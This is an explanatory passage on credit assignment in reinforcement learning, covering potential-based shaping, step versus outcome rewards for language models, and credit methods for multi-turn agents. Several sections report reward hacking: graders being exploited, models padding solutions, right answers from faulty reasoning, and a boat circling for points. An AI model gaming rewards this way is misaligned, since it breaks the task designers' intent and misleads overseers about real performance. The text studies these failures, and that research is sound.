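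The two agents' values for any action in a state differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in that state. If the agents choose by comparing the values of actions, as almost all do, they behave identically. So when a task is small enough to store every value in a table, the designer can use the potential as the table's starting values instead of changing the rewards. Wiewiora thought shaping might still be useful when states vary continuously.

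The equivalence also means that a bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic starting values avoid this in tasks where outcomes don't depend on chance.

Policy-gradient methods that use full returns have a similar limitation. If the final potential is 0, the shaped return from step *t* is G_t − Φ(s_t), so shaping is equivalent to subtracting a baseline. Suppose the potential is the web shop agent's estimated chance of passing, which rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when it discovers the fault. If the agent passes, the discovery scores 0.8 and the useless edit scores 0.3. If the agent fails, they score −0.2 and −0.7.

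If the estimate is right and the agent passes 70 per cent of the time after the discovery, these scores average 0.5 for the discovery and 0 for the edit. The scores only settle at these averages over many attempts. RUDDER would give the same credit in a single attempt, because it counts only the immediate change in the prediction. To get this benefit from a potential, the designer has to shorten the horizon as well as add the rewards.

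### The best potential is most of the answer

Ideally, the potential of each state would be its value under the best policy. For the chain of 50 states with a reward of 1 at the end, where one-step learning was very slow, this means a potential of 1 for every state and 0 for the end. The final reward becomes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Every reward is then 0, so value estimates that start at 0 are correct before training begins.

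When the agent has a choice, the best action earns 0 on average with this potential and every worse action earns less, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. But to set such a potential, the designer must already know how good every state is, which is most of what the agent was supposed to learn.

In practice, designers have to base the potential on an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested one task on a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the number of moves left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that as the potential. In another task, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, so the potential depended on how many it had already collected.

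Even a perfect potential may not help much if the starting action values are wrong. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this on a 25 by 25 grid. If all action values start at 0, trying the best action leaves its value at 0, the same as every untried action. If they start slightly below 0, trying the best action immediately raises its value above those of the untried actions.

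### Using an estimate to rule out bad routes

Value estimates can save more time if the algorithm uses them to decide where to explore. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analysed an algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. They made the bonus smaller in states with low estimated values. They also used the estimates to cap the values the agent could learn, assuming that a state's true value was at most β times its estimate.

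Suppose β is 1.5 and the room behind a left-hand door has an estimated value of 0.2. Its true value is then at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If the agent knows that the right-hand door is worth 0.6, it can ignore the left-hand room and everything it could reach only through that room. Gupta and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward the agent loses while learning. The main term of this limit depends on the number of states the agent can't rule out using the estimates, rather than the total number of states. The largest estimated value also replaces part of the dependence on the horizon, and may be much smaller than the horizon.

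In simulated mazes, the benefit was large when the agent started in the middle of a corridor, with the goal at one end and many useless states at the other. It was much smaller when the agent started at one end and could explore in only one direction. Poor estimates did little harm in an open grid but slowed learning considerably in corridors, where few paths led to the goal. The researchers made their estimates by distorting the true values, so these results don't show how easily a designer could get a good estimate.

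### Using an estimate to shorten the horizon

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let an estimate of value, h, replace part of the distant future. Their method changes both the reward and the discount factor:

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γ h(s′)

new discount factor = λγ

Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1, separate from the λ used for eligibility traces. The agent faces the original task at λ = 1 and considers only the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state at λ = 0. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the new discount factor is about 0.94, which shortens the agent's time scale from about 100 steps to about 17.

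The shorter task is easier to learn, but errors in h can now change which policy is best. Cheng and colleagues proved that if every estimate is within ε of the best policy's value, the resulting bias is at most

ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)²

With the same settings, this is about 35ε. Adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change the agent's choices, which depend only on the differences between states' estimates.

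A value estimate can therefore be useful even if it comes from a bad policy. In a small example, a minor reward lay close to the agent on one side, while the best route led the other way, through a penalty. A policy that moved at random earned less than a short-sighted policy, but its values guided the agent better because they rose in roughly the right direction. The short-sighted policy's values reflected its tendency to take the nearby reward.

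Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 training runs for each. In one, a robot arm had to reach a target and got no reward for partial progress. The standard algorithm learned little, with or without potential-based rewards, but the new method soon learned the task using a simple estimate based on distance. In the other four tasks, the estimates came from recordings of earlier agents. The method usually learned much faster, although the gain was small in one task and the method may have settled on a worse policy in another.

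The standard algorithm performed worse with potential-based rewards than with the original rewards. This is consistent with the theorem, because the ranking of policies hadn't changed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the algorithm was sensitive to the changed size of the rewards and, unlike their own algorithm, did not use the estimate to shorten the horizon. In one task where they varied λ, performance fell when λ rose above 0.98, which supports the idea that the shorter horizon caused the faster learning.

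### How experts write rewards

Designers who write step rewards by hand usually keep adjusting them until the agent learns well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether rewards chosen this way also work with other algorithms and settings. Their agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task was to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty.

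The researchers tried 5,196 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The functions' rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. With one reward function, the agent spent about 13,000 steps without hunger over all of training at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,000 at 0.8.

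Many of these rewards were combinations that no sensible designer would choose, so the result may exaggerate the problem. The researchers also compared four algorithms on 107 human-written reward functions that all described the task correctly in at least the easier layouts. The rankings again had little in common, and only one of the six pairs of algorithms had a correlation above 0.2. These figures are less certain because there were so few reward functions.

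The 107 reward functions came from a study of 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The available algorithms could learn from the true measure of success alone, but 97 per cent of participants added other rewards. Fifty-three per cent of participants submitted a reward for which the best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid.

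Booth and colleagues also looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

Rewards were incorrect mainly because people rated how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay by the water and drink, even though the ranking of states looks sensible. By staying there, the agent gets 0.3 at most steps, while a trip to the food could end in a long walk back at −1 per step.

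The participant's ratings would not have done this harm if they had been used as potentials. If the agent had earned 1 point for each step without hunger, plus the change in rating from one state to the next, staying by the water would no longer have been the best policy. Potential-based shaping suits the way these experts thought, because designers can rate states without working out what an agent could earn by staying in one. But Gupta and colleagues report that people rarely use it.

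### What a designer trades for faster feedback

Step rewards reduce delay and noise, but they rely on the designer's theory of what counts as progress. In the earlier example of a 100-step task with one decisive step, an algorithm needed 792 episodes of each kind to identify the right action from returns. If a step reward shows the action's effect immediately, with the same variance of 1, the algorithm needs only 8 of each.

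If the step reward favours the wrong action by the same amount, 8 episodes of each kind are also enough to teach the agent to choose it. More data reduces errors caused by noise, but when the reward itself is wrong, it makes the agent more certain of the wrong action. This is true whether the step reward comes from a formula or, as is common with language models, from another model trained to grade steps.

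An imperfect step reward can therefore help when episodes are scarce but do harm when they are plentiful. Cheng and colleagues allow for this by gradually raising λ towards 1, so that the estimate influences the agent less as training goes on. The agent may still not recover from an error in the estimate, because by then it may have stopped trying the actions that would reveal the error.

Outcome rewards can be wrong too, as when the web shop's tests miss the failure in October. Potential-based shaping can't correct this, because it preserves the best policy for the outcome reward even when that reward is wrong. If OpenAI had added potential-based rewards to the boat game's score, circling the lagoon would still have scored more than finishing the race.

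*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows how hard it is to find a safe substitute for the true goal. If an agent can choose actions with any probabilities, and two reward functions, neither of them constant, rank its policies differently, then some change of policy will raise one reward and lower the other. Safe substitutes can exist when the agent can choose from only a limited set of policies.

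Sometimes a designer wants a step reward to change the best policy, as with a penalty each time the boat hits another boat. If the designer cares about collisions as well as winning, that penalty is part of the goal and belongs in the true reward. A bonus for approaching the finish line is only meant to help the agent learn how to win, so it should be potential-based or fade out during training.

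## What have language models shown about rewarding steps and rewarding final answers?

A language model that solves a maths problem usually writes out its reasoning line by line and then gives an answer. A computer can check the answer, but a person or another model has to judge the reasoning. Researchers have compared rewarding the final answer (outcome rewards) with rewarding each line of reasoning (step rewards), and found that a method can improve the answers without improving the reasoning.

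### Right answers for wrong reasons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested both kinds of feedback on school word problems. One version of their model learned by imitating human-written solutions, which counts as step feedback because the model learns to copy every line. Another version started with only five worked examples. It attempted each problem 96 times, learned to imitate the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process.

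The two versions got the right answer about equally often. When the researchers took the most common answer from 96 attempts, the first version was wrong 22.3 per cent of the time and the second 23.5 per cent.

The two versions differed more in their reasoning. Human raters checked 200 correctly answered problems for each version and found at least one wrong step in 11.4 per cent of the first version's solutions and 19.8 per cent of the second's. One solution correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, then stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number to get the right answer for two days. The error rates are uncertain because raters often disagreed. The second version's rate would be 7.9 per cent if both raters had to find an error and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

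Uesato and colleagues also trained graders, usually called reward models, separate networks that score solutions. An outcome grader is trained on whether each solution's answer was right, and a step grader is trained on human judgements of each step. The second version's rate of wrong steps fell to 5.5 per cent when it was trained on an outcome grader's scores instead of the answers themselves. The rate was 12.4 per cent when the same grader chose the final solution but was not used in training.

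This is surprising, because nobody had told the outcome grader which steps were wrong. Yet its scores for individual steps agreed with the human judgements 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels it had learned from only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can spot a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in subjects other than maths, where bad steps can more easily lead to results that look good.

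The best models first imitated human solutions and then trained with a grader. They got 12.7 per cent of final answers wrong with an outcome grader and 12.9 per cent with a step grader, so the human step labels gave no visible advantage. But the step grader was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions.

### Choosing a solution and training a model

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used far more labels and harder problems. People working for OpenAI labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. The researchers then generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 other problems and had each grader choose one. The step grader chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems. The outcome grader did only slightly better than taking the most common answer.

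The step grader was also better on 234 questions from recent exams that the models could not have seen in training. It chose correctly 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome grader and 61.3 per cent for picking the most common answer.

The two graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used the large step grader in place of human labellers and trained the small graders on identical solutions. Step labels gave better results for every amount of data tested. The labels stopped at the first mistake, so the only extra information they provided was where each faulty solution first went wrong.

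A grader learns very little from one more failure at a hard problem, but it learns what to look for when a label shows that line 7 was wrong. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of labelling also explains why Uesato and colleagues saw no advantage from step labels. In Lightman and colleagues' results, a few step labels were about as useful as many outcome labels.

However, they never trained the model that wrote the solutions with reinforcement learning. Choosing among solutions is a much less demanding test of a grader than training a model on its scores. Suppose a grader gives top marks to an odd kind of wrong solution that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts. If the grader chooses from 100 attempts, such a solution will be among them about 1 per cent of the time. If the model is trained on the grader's scores, each appearance makes the solution more likely to appear again, and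 it may eventually make up most of what the model writes.

### One score for a whole attempt

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used to be the standard reinforcement learning method for training language models. It trains a second network to estimate the value of the text so far. This value network is typically about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to train when only the last token gets a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses no value network.

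In GRPO, the model attempts the same question several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a geometry problem eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.58.

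Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If a correct attempt includes a 300-token false start, each of those tokens gets +1.73, the same as each token in the line that solved the problem. If the reasoning in a wrong attempt is sound until a mistake in the last line, each token in the earlier lines also gets −0.58. The algorithm also limits how far one update can change the model.

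| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of every token in a right attempt | Advantage of every token in a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

*VeriGate* (2026) points out that if all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. For a problem the model solves 1 per cent of the time, this happens to 92 per cent of groups of eight and 53 per cent of groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more attempts per question than other methods, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

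Some developers discard groups whose attempts all have the same result. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This makes each update more informative, but it can't help with a problem the model never solves.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO with step rewards. A grader scores each step, the algorithm rescales the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the rescaled scores from its own step onwards. If a solution's three steps have rescaled scores of +1, +0.5 and −2, their tokens get advantages of −0.5, −1.5 and −2. The correct first step is still discouraged, but less than the mistaken third step. A solution with many above-average steps can also get more reward than an equally good short one, so the model could gain by padding its solutions.

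The step version did better than the outcome version on two sets of maths problems. The model was small, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both versions used trained graders, so the experiment doesn't compare step rewards with a simple check of the answer.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 used outcome rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that rewards based on a simple check of the answer could produce large gains in maths. DeepSeek used GRPO to train a first model, R1-Zero, on maths, coding and logic questions, with 16 attempts at each. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. On a 2024 school maths competition, the share of problems R1-Zero solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

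DeepSeek had also tried step graders and reported three difficulties. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to judge whether a step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect in large numbers. Even careful human labels can be unreliable, and *DeepSeekMath* cites a report that about 20 per cent of those collected for Lightman and colleagues were wrong.

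The third difficulty was reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in a way its designers did not want. DeepSeek concluded that this was inevitable once a trained grader scored the steps, and that retraining the grader in response would take more resources and complicate training. Like Lightman and colleagues, it found that step graders were good at ranking finished solutions, but it judged that their benefits in large-scale training were small compared with the extra computation.

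This was an account of the company's experience, not a controlled comparison, and DeepSeek said its failures did not prove the approach could not work. DeepSeek still used trained graders for the final R1 model to score helpfulness and harmlessness, where no simple check exists. It used the helpfulness scores and other preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

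Outcome rewards also depended on a capable starting model. DeepSeek's early attempts with smaller models (7 and 16 billion parameters) brought no meaningful improvement on the same competition, as would be expected if those models rarely earned a reward. *DeepSeekMath* had found that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer right more often, but did not make it more likely that at least one of many attempts was right. In that experiment, the training seemed to make the model more consistent at solving problems it could already sometimes solve.

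### Trying again from the middle

A designer can measure a step's value without a grader by letting the model finish the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in place of PPO's value network. If three of nine continuations succeed from before a step and eight of nine from after it, the step's advantage is 8/9 − 3/9, or 0.56, and every token in the step gets that advantage.

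These estimates are right on average but noisy. If the true chance of success is 50 per cent both before and after a useless step, the difference between the success rates of two sets of nine continuations has a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. More continuations reduce the noise but take longer to generate.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. In one example, a single step contained the key insight, and the model always solved the problem after it. PPO's value network was bad at finding such steps, and it did barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. This helps to explain why GRPO can do well without a value network.

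The researchers trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems. Models trained with VinePPO got more answers right than those trained with PPO, GRPO and the other methods tested. Each update took longer, but VinePPO needed fewer of them and reached the other methods' best results in as little as a third of the time. Its models also did better on new problems than other methods' models with the same accuracy on the training problems.

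The method avoids two of DeepSeek's difficulties, because there are no step labels to buy and no trained grader to exploit. But it measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is correct, so it barely penalises a mistake that the model reliably corrects later.

Measuring progress with the model's own continuations also fails when the model is too weak. If it never solves the problem from either before or after a step, both points have an estimated value of 0, and the step earns no credit. Amrith Setlur and colleagues proposed measuring progress with a different model, called a prover. Suppose the prover succeeds 10 per cent of the time when it continues from before a step and 40 per cent of the time when it continues from after it. The step then earns a bonus based on the increase of 30 percentage points, even if the model in training still can't finish the solution.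 The prover must not be too strong, because if it succeeds from any point, its success rate is the same whether or not a step helped.

These bonuses are changes in a score, as in potential-based shaping, so most of them would cancel if earlier steps also got credit for them. Each bonus therefore has to count only towards the step that earned it. But then the guarantee of potential-based shaping no longer applies, and the model may learn to write steps that help the prover more than they help the model.

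### Step rewards learned from final answers

Another approach is to derive step rewards from outcomes alone. PRIME, a method that Ganqu Cui and colleagues published in 2025, trains a language model as an outcome grader. The grader's score for a solution is

score = β × log(probability under the grader / probability under a reference model)

where β is a constant. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum with one term per token. If the grader gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, that token's reward is β × log 2. The grader can keep learning from the results of new attempts as training goes on, which makes it harder to exploit.

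As in the method of Jia and colleagues, wrong token rewards can add up to the right score, so a grader could predict outcomes well and still penalise the wrong line. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) used ProcessBench to test a grader from the PRIME work. The task in ProcessBench is to find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there is none. The PRIME grader scored 34.5 out of 100, while a grader trained on the human labels collected for Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5. This shows that the PRIME grader is poor at locating mistakes, but its rewards may still be useful for training.

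Fan and colleagues argue that outcome rewards can teach a model to check individual steps if it has to write out its reasoning first. Their model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step of the solution as right or wrong, then judges the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the overall judgement is right and 0 otherwise, so the step labels don't affect it. The researchers expected a model that checked the steps carefully to judge more solutions correctly and so earn more reward.

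They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong. Its ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than any other trained grader they tested. A similar model's score rose by 13.9 points when they trained it to give labels with written reasoning, but by only 0.7 points when they trained it to give labels alone.

Fan and colleagues support the argument with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning reveals about the step labels:

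information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

D is whether the solution is right, R is the model's internal representation before it starts to reason, and Y is the set of correct step labels. H measures uncertainty in bits, P_e is how often the model's judgement is wrong, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty of an event with that probability. If the solution is equally likely to be right or wrong given R, the first term is 1 bit. If the model's judgement is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the second is 0.47 bits. If the step labels leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about whether the solution is right, the reasoning contains at least 0.43 bits of information about those labels.

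The formula also shows when the effect should weaken:

- The model can guess the outcome without checking the steps.
- Training doesn't make its judgements more accurate.
- The steps don't settle the outcome, as when an agent fails because it left something out.

Fan and colleagues add the condition that the model must already be able to reason reliably step by step. One model with 7 billion parameters got better at judging whole solutions, but its ability to find mistakes peaked early and then declined. It had apparently learned to recognise solutions that were probably wrong without identifying what was wrong with them.

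The evidence that models learn to locate mistakes comes from the experiments, not from the bound. In maths, a statement that the solution is wrong already gives information about the steps, since it means that at least one is probably wrong. Reasoning that contained only this statement could satisfy the bound without locating any mistake.

These experiments trained models to grade solutions, not to write them. Better grading also made little difference to how well the models chose answers. When the 4-billion-parameter model chose from eight solutions to each problem, it was right 72.8 per cent of the time before training and 73.3 per cent after. The most common answer was right 67.8 per cent of the time.

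### A teacher for every token

A stronger model can give much denser feedback than a check of the final answer. In the simplest form of distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's solutions, so it learns from every token the teacher wrote. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. It also trained a separate copy of one of these starting models, with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled version of that model solved 72.6 per cent of the 2024 competition problems in a single attempt, and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 47.0 per cent.

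This comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, which learned to reason largely from outcome rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical, but that going beyond existing abilities may still require larger models and more reinforcement learning.

A student model that only copies finished solutions gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution and a teacher model scores each token, so a 1,000-token solution produces 1,000 scores. Each score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the score is −2.3, and training strongly discourages that token. If both give it 0.9, the score is 0. However, a low score may only reflect a difference in style, and the teacher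 may be wrong.

Self-distillation, which researchers developed further in 2025 and 2026, uses the same model as student and teacher. The teacher also receives feedback, such as an error message from a failed program or a correct solution, and scores the tokens that the student wrote without that feedback. If the error message shows that a loop ran one time too many, the teacher should give a low probability to the token that set the loop's limit. This works only if the model can interpret the feedback. A teacher that has received the answer may also favour stating it without working it out, which trains the student to guess.

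### What happens when the budgets are equal

Dense feedback usually takes more computation per attempt, so a fair comparison should give more attempts to the method that needs less. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave every method 64 training attempts per question, but did not count VinePPO's extra continuations. If a solution has ten equal steps, nine continuations from the start of each step produce as much text as about 50 complete solutions. GRPO could make many more attempts with the same amount of text.

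Their measurements of time are a better guide because they include the time spent generating the continuations. VinePPO was faster by this measure, but the models were small and the problems fairly short. *From Reasoning to Agentic* puts solutions to hard competition problems at 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens, compared with about 500 for simple ones. Continuations of such long solutions would take much longer to generate, and it isn't clear that VinePPO would still be faster.

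Developers are still looking for cheaper step rewards. *GRPO-VPS* (2026), for example, divides each attempt into segments and adds a reward for progress to GRPO. Jia and colleagues proved that outcome data can replace step data up to polynomial factors, but step rewards may still be worthwhile because a polynomial factor can mean training on many times more data.

The answer may also depend on whether difficult problems or computation are scarcer. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that few very difficult problems have answers a computer can check. A developer who has run out of them may be willing to spend more computation on each one, but a developer with plenty may prefer to try more problems with a simple outcome reward.

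Even when methods use equal computation, a comparison needs to check their reasoning as well as their answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues judged every method by how often its final answer was right, so their results don't show whether better credit assignment also prevents the faulty reasoning that Uesato and colleagues found behind correct answers.

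## How is credit assigned when an AI agent acts over many turns?

A solution to a maths problem is one piece of text that the model writes by itself. When an agent uses tools, each turn also depends on files, websites or people outside the model. The attempts are also much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives these typical figures for common test tasks:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
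| Competition maths | 1 | 10,000 to over 30,000 |
| Simulated housework or shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench) | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

### What changes when a model uses tools

VinePPO can restart a maths solution from any step by feeding the earlier text back into the model. To restart a software task, a developer also has to restore every file, database and running program. Some changes can't be reversed, such as an email the agent has sent or an update to a website since the agent last visited it.

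An agent also sees only part of its surroundings. If a search finds nothing, the result alone doesn't show whether the agent searched badly, the information didn't exist, or the search was sensible but failed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* notes that most current methods don't separate these cases. Intermediate results are also hard to check. A grader can often tell whether a line of algebra is right, but the value of a search query depends on what it returns and how the agent uses it.

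Actions also differ in importance. Choosing the wrong tool can ruin an attempt, while untidy formatting rarely matters, yet GRPO gives both the same score. In one experiment described in the survey, agents trained this way ended up repeating safe actions. The survey later qualifies its estimate of how much noise extra turns add, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together.

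Of the 56 core methods for assigning credit in the survey, 31 are for agents or for both agents and reasoning, 21 are for reasoning alone and 4 are for several agents working together. Of the 42 methods examined more closely, 32 try to address the lack of checkable intermediate results and 19 limited replay, but only 10 try to address hidden information.

Some methods train a separate network to judge each turn. AgentPRM learns each turn's value from the value of the next turn, as in temporal-difference learning, and the AgentPRM paper reports that this uses data eight times as efficiently as rerunning the task from every turn. SWEET-RL trains a judge that can see the correct answer, which the agent can't. Other methods assign credit directly from the agent's attempts, without a trained judge.

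### Comparing actions from the same state

Several attempts at one task often pass through the same situation. In 2025 Lang Feng and colleagues used this fact in group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO), which compares what different attempts did there, without rerunning anything. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how it works. The algorithm gathers all the steps at which the agent received the same observation and calculates the discounted return from each. Then

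step advantage = (return from this step − average return from matching steps) / standard deviation

It multiplies this by a constant and adds it to the GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

Suppose three attempts at a household task reach the same view of a kitchen. In the first, the agent opens the fridge and finishes 5 steps later. In the second, it opens a drawer and finishes 15 steps later. In the third, it leaves the room and fails. With γ = 0.95, the returns are 0.77, 0.46 and 0, so the step advantages are about +1.14, +0.16 and −1.30. GRPO would give the first two attempts equal credit.

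The method depends on finding matching states, so if only one attempt reaches a state, there is nothing to compare that attempt with. Two steps can also look the same but differ in something important. For example, an agent in front of a closed fridge may or may not be carrying the apple it has to cool.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO by training two versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5. The version with 1.5 billion parameters completed 86.7 per cent of ALFWorld tasks when trained with GiGPO, compared with 72.8 per cent with GRPO. For the version with 7 billion, the figures were 90.8 and 77.6 per cent. The gains on WebShop were about 9 to 11 percentage points. But both tests are short, with usual limits of 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop.

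### Asking the model in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment gives an action more credit if knowing the outcome makes the action look more likely. Harutyunyan and colleagues had to train an extra model to estimate this. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, which uses the agent's own model instead. After a successful attempt, HCAPO adds the outcome to the model's input and measures the probability the model now gives to each action the agent took. The model doesn't have to generate any new text, so this step takes only about 8 per cent of the training time.

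The original theory divides an action's hindsight probability by the action's probability before anyone knew the outcome. HCAPO instead divides it by the average hindsight probability of the actions in the attempt. If an attempt has three actions with hindsight probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. HCAPO multiplies the attempt's discounted reward by these ratios, rescales the results and adds them to the GRPO advantage.

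This shortcut can give credit to actions just because they were obvious. If a room has only one door, opening it is almost certain whether or not the attempt succeeds, so the true ratio is about 1. HCAPO may still give that action one of the highest ratios in the attempt. The method also can't pick out the good steps in a failed attempt, because the reward is 0 and any ratio times 0 is 0.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded at 91.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8 per cent of WebShop tasks. It beat GRPO by 13.8 and 7.7 points, but its leads of 0.6 and 1.0 points over GiGPO were smaller than the variation between training runs. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers instead of running those methods themselves. A version of HCAPO that spread credit over neighbouring steps reached 96.9 per cent on ALFWorld.

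On WebShop, agents trained with HCAPO took about 5.8 steps per attempt on average, compared with 7.8 under GRPO, which suggests that the method discouraged some useless actions. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may judge past actions poorly, and that adding the outcome to the input produces text unlike what the model normally sees.

### Hindsight from success rates

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, found a way to calculate hindsight credit without asking the model. By Bayes' rule, for an attempt that succeeds,

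P(action | state, success) / P(action | state) = P(success | state, action) / P(success | state)

If an action always leads to the same next state, P(success | state, action) is the chance of success from that next state. The algorithm then needs only one number for each state, its chance of success, instead of a probability for every action the agent might have written. A step's credit is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success from the next state and the chance from the current one.

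Suppose the agent succeeds half the time from the kitchen, 80 per cent of the time after opening the fridge and 20 per cent of the time after opening a drawer. Opening the fridge gets a credit of ln(0.8/0.5), or +0.47, and opening the drawer gets ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. As in potential-based shaping, the credit is the change in a score. But the algorithm then rescales the credits among all actions taken from the same state, so they no longer cancel over an attempt.

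The algorithm estimates the chances of success by merging eight attempts at the same task into one map, in which each state appears once. It works backwards from the final successes and failures, reducing the estimate by 5 per cent per step so that shorter routes score higher. Unlike HCAPO, it can reward the steps that led an agent to a promising state, even if the agent then made a mistake and the attempt failed.

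With the smaller Qwen2.5 model, GraphHCA succeeded at 95.7 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 71.1 per cent for GRPO, 89.5 for GiGPO and 87.0 for HCAPO. It did 4.7 points better than GraphGPO, which scores steps by the shortest observed route to success. When Zhu and colleagues made GraphHCA rely on the best observed continuation instead of the average one, its success rate fell to 90.1 per cent. So it helps to know how often a state leads to success, as well as whether it can.

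The advantage was much smaller on WebShop. GraphHCA tied with GraphGPO at 81.3 per cent with the smaller model and reached 82.4 per cent with the larger one, against 82.0 for GiGPO. Zhu and colleagues also used GraphHCA to train a 3-billion-parameter model to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from pictures of the board. The model solved 84.0 per cent of small puzzles, compared with 71.1 per cent when trained with GRPO.

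The formula assumes that actions have predictable results and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. These assumptions are reasonable in a simulated kitchen. On a real website, the same click may load a page or time out, and the method would credit or blame the click for the difference. An agent repairing a large program may also never return to exactly the same state, so the algorithm would have nothing to merge.

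### How much of the gain comes from better credit?

An agent's success rate can rise without better credit assignment. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a short judgement of its progress before each action. The method, Self-Guide, scores each judgement as +0.1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −0.1 if negative, and adds the total to the final reward. This makes the reward denser, but GRPO then spreads the combined reward evenly over the attempt, so every action in the attempt still gets the same credit.

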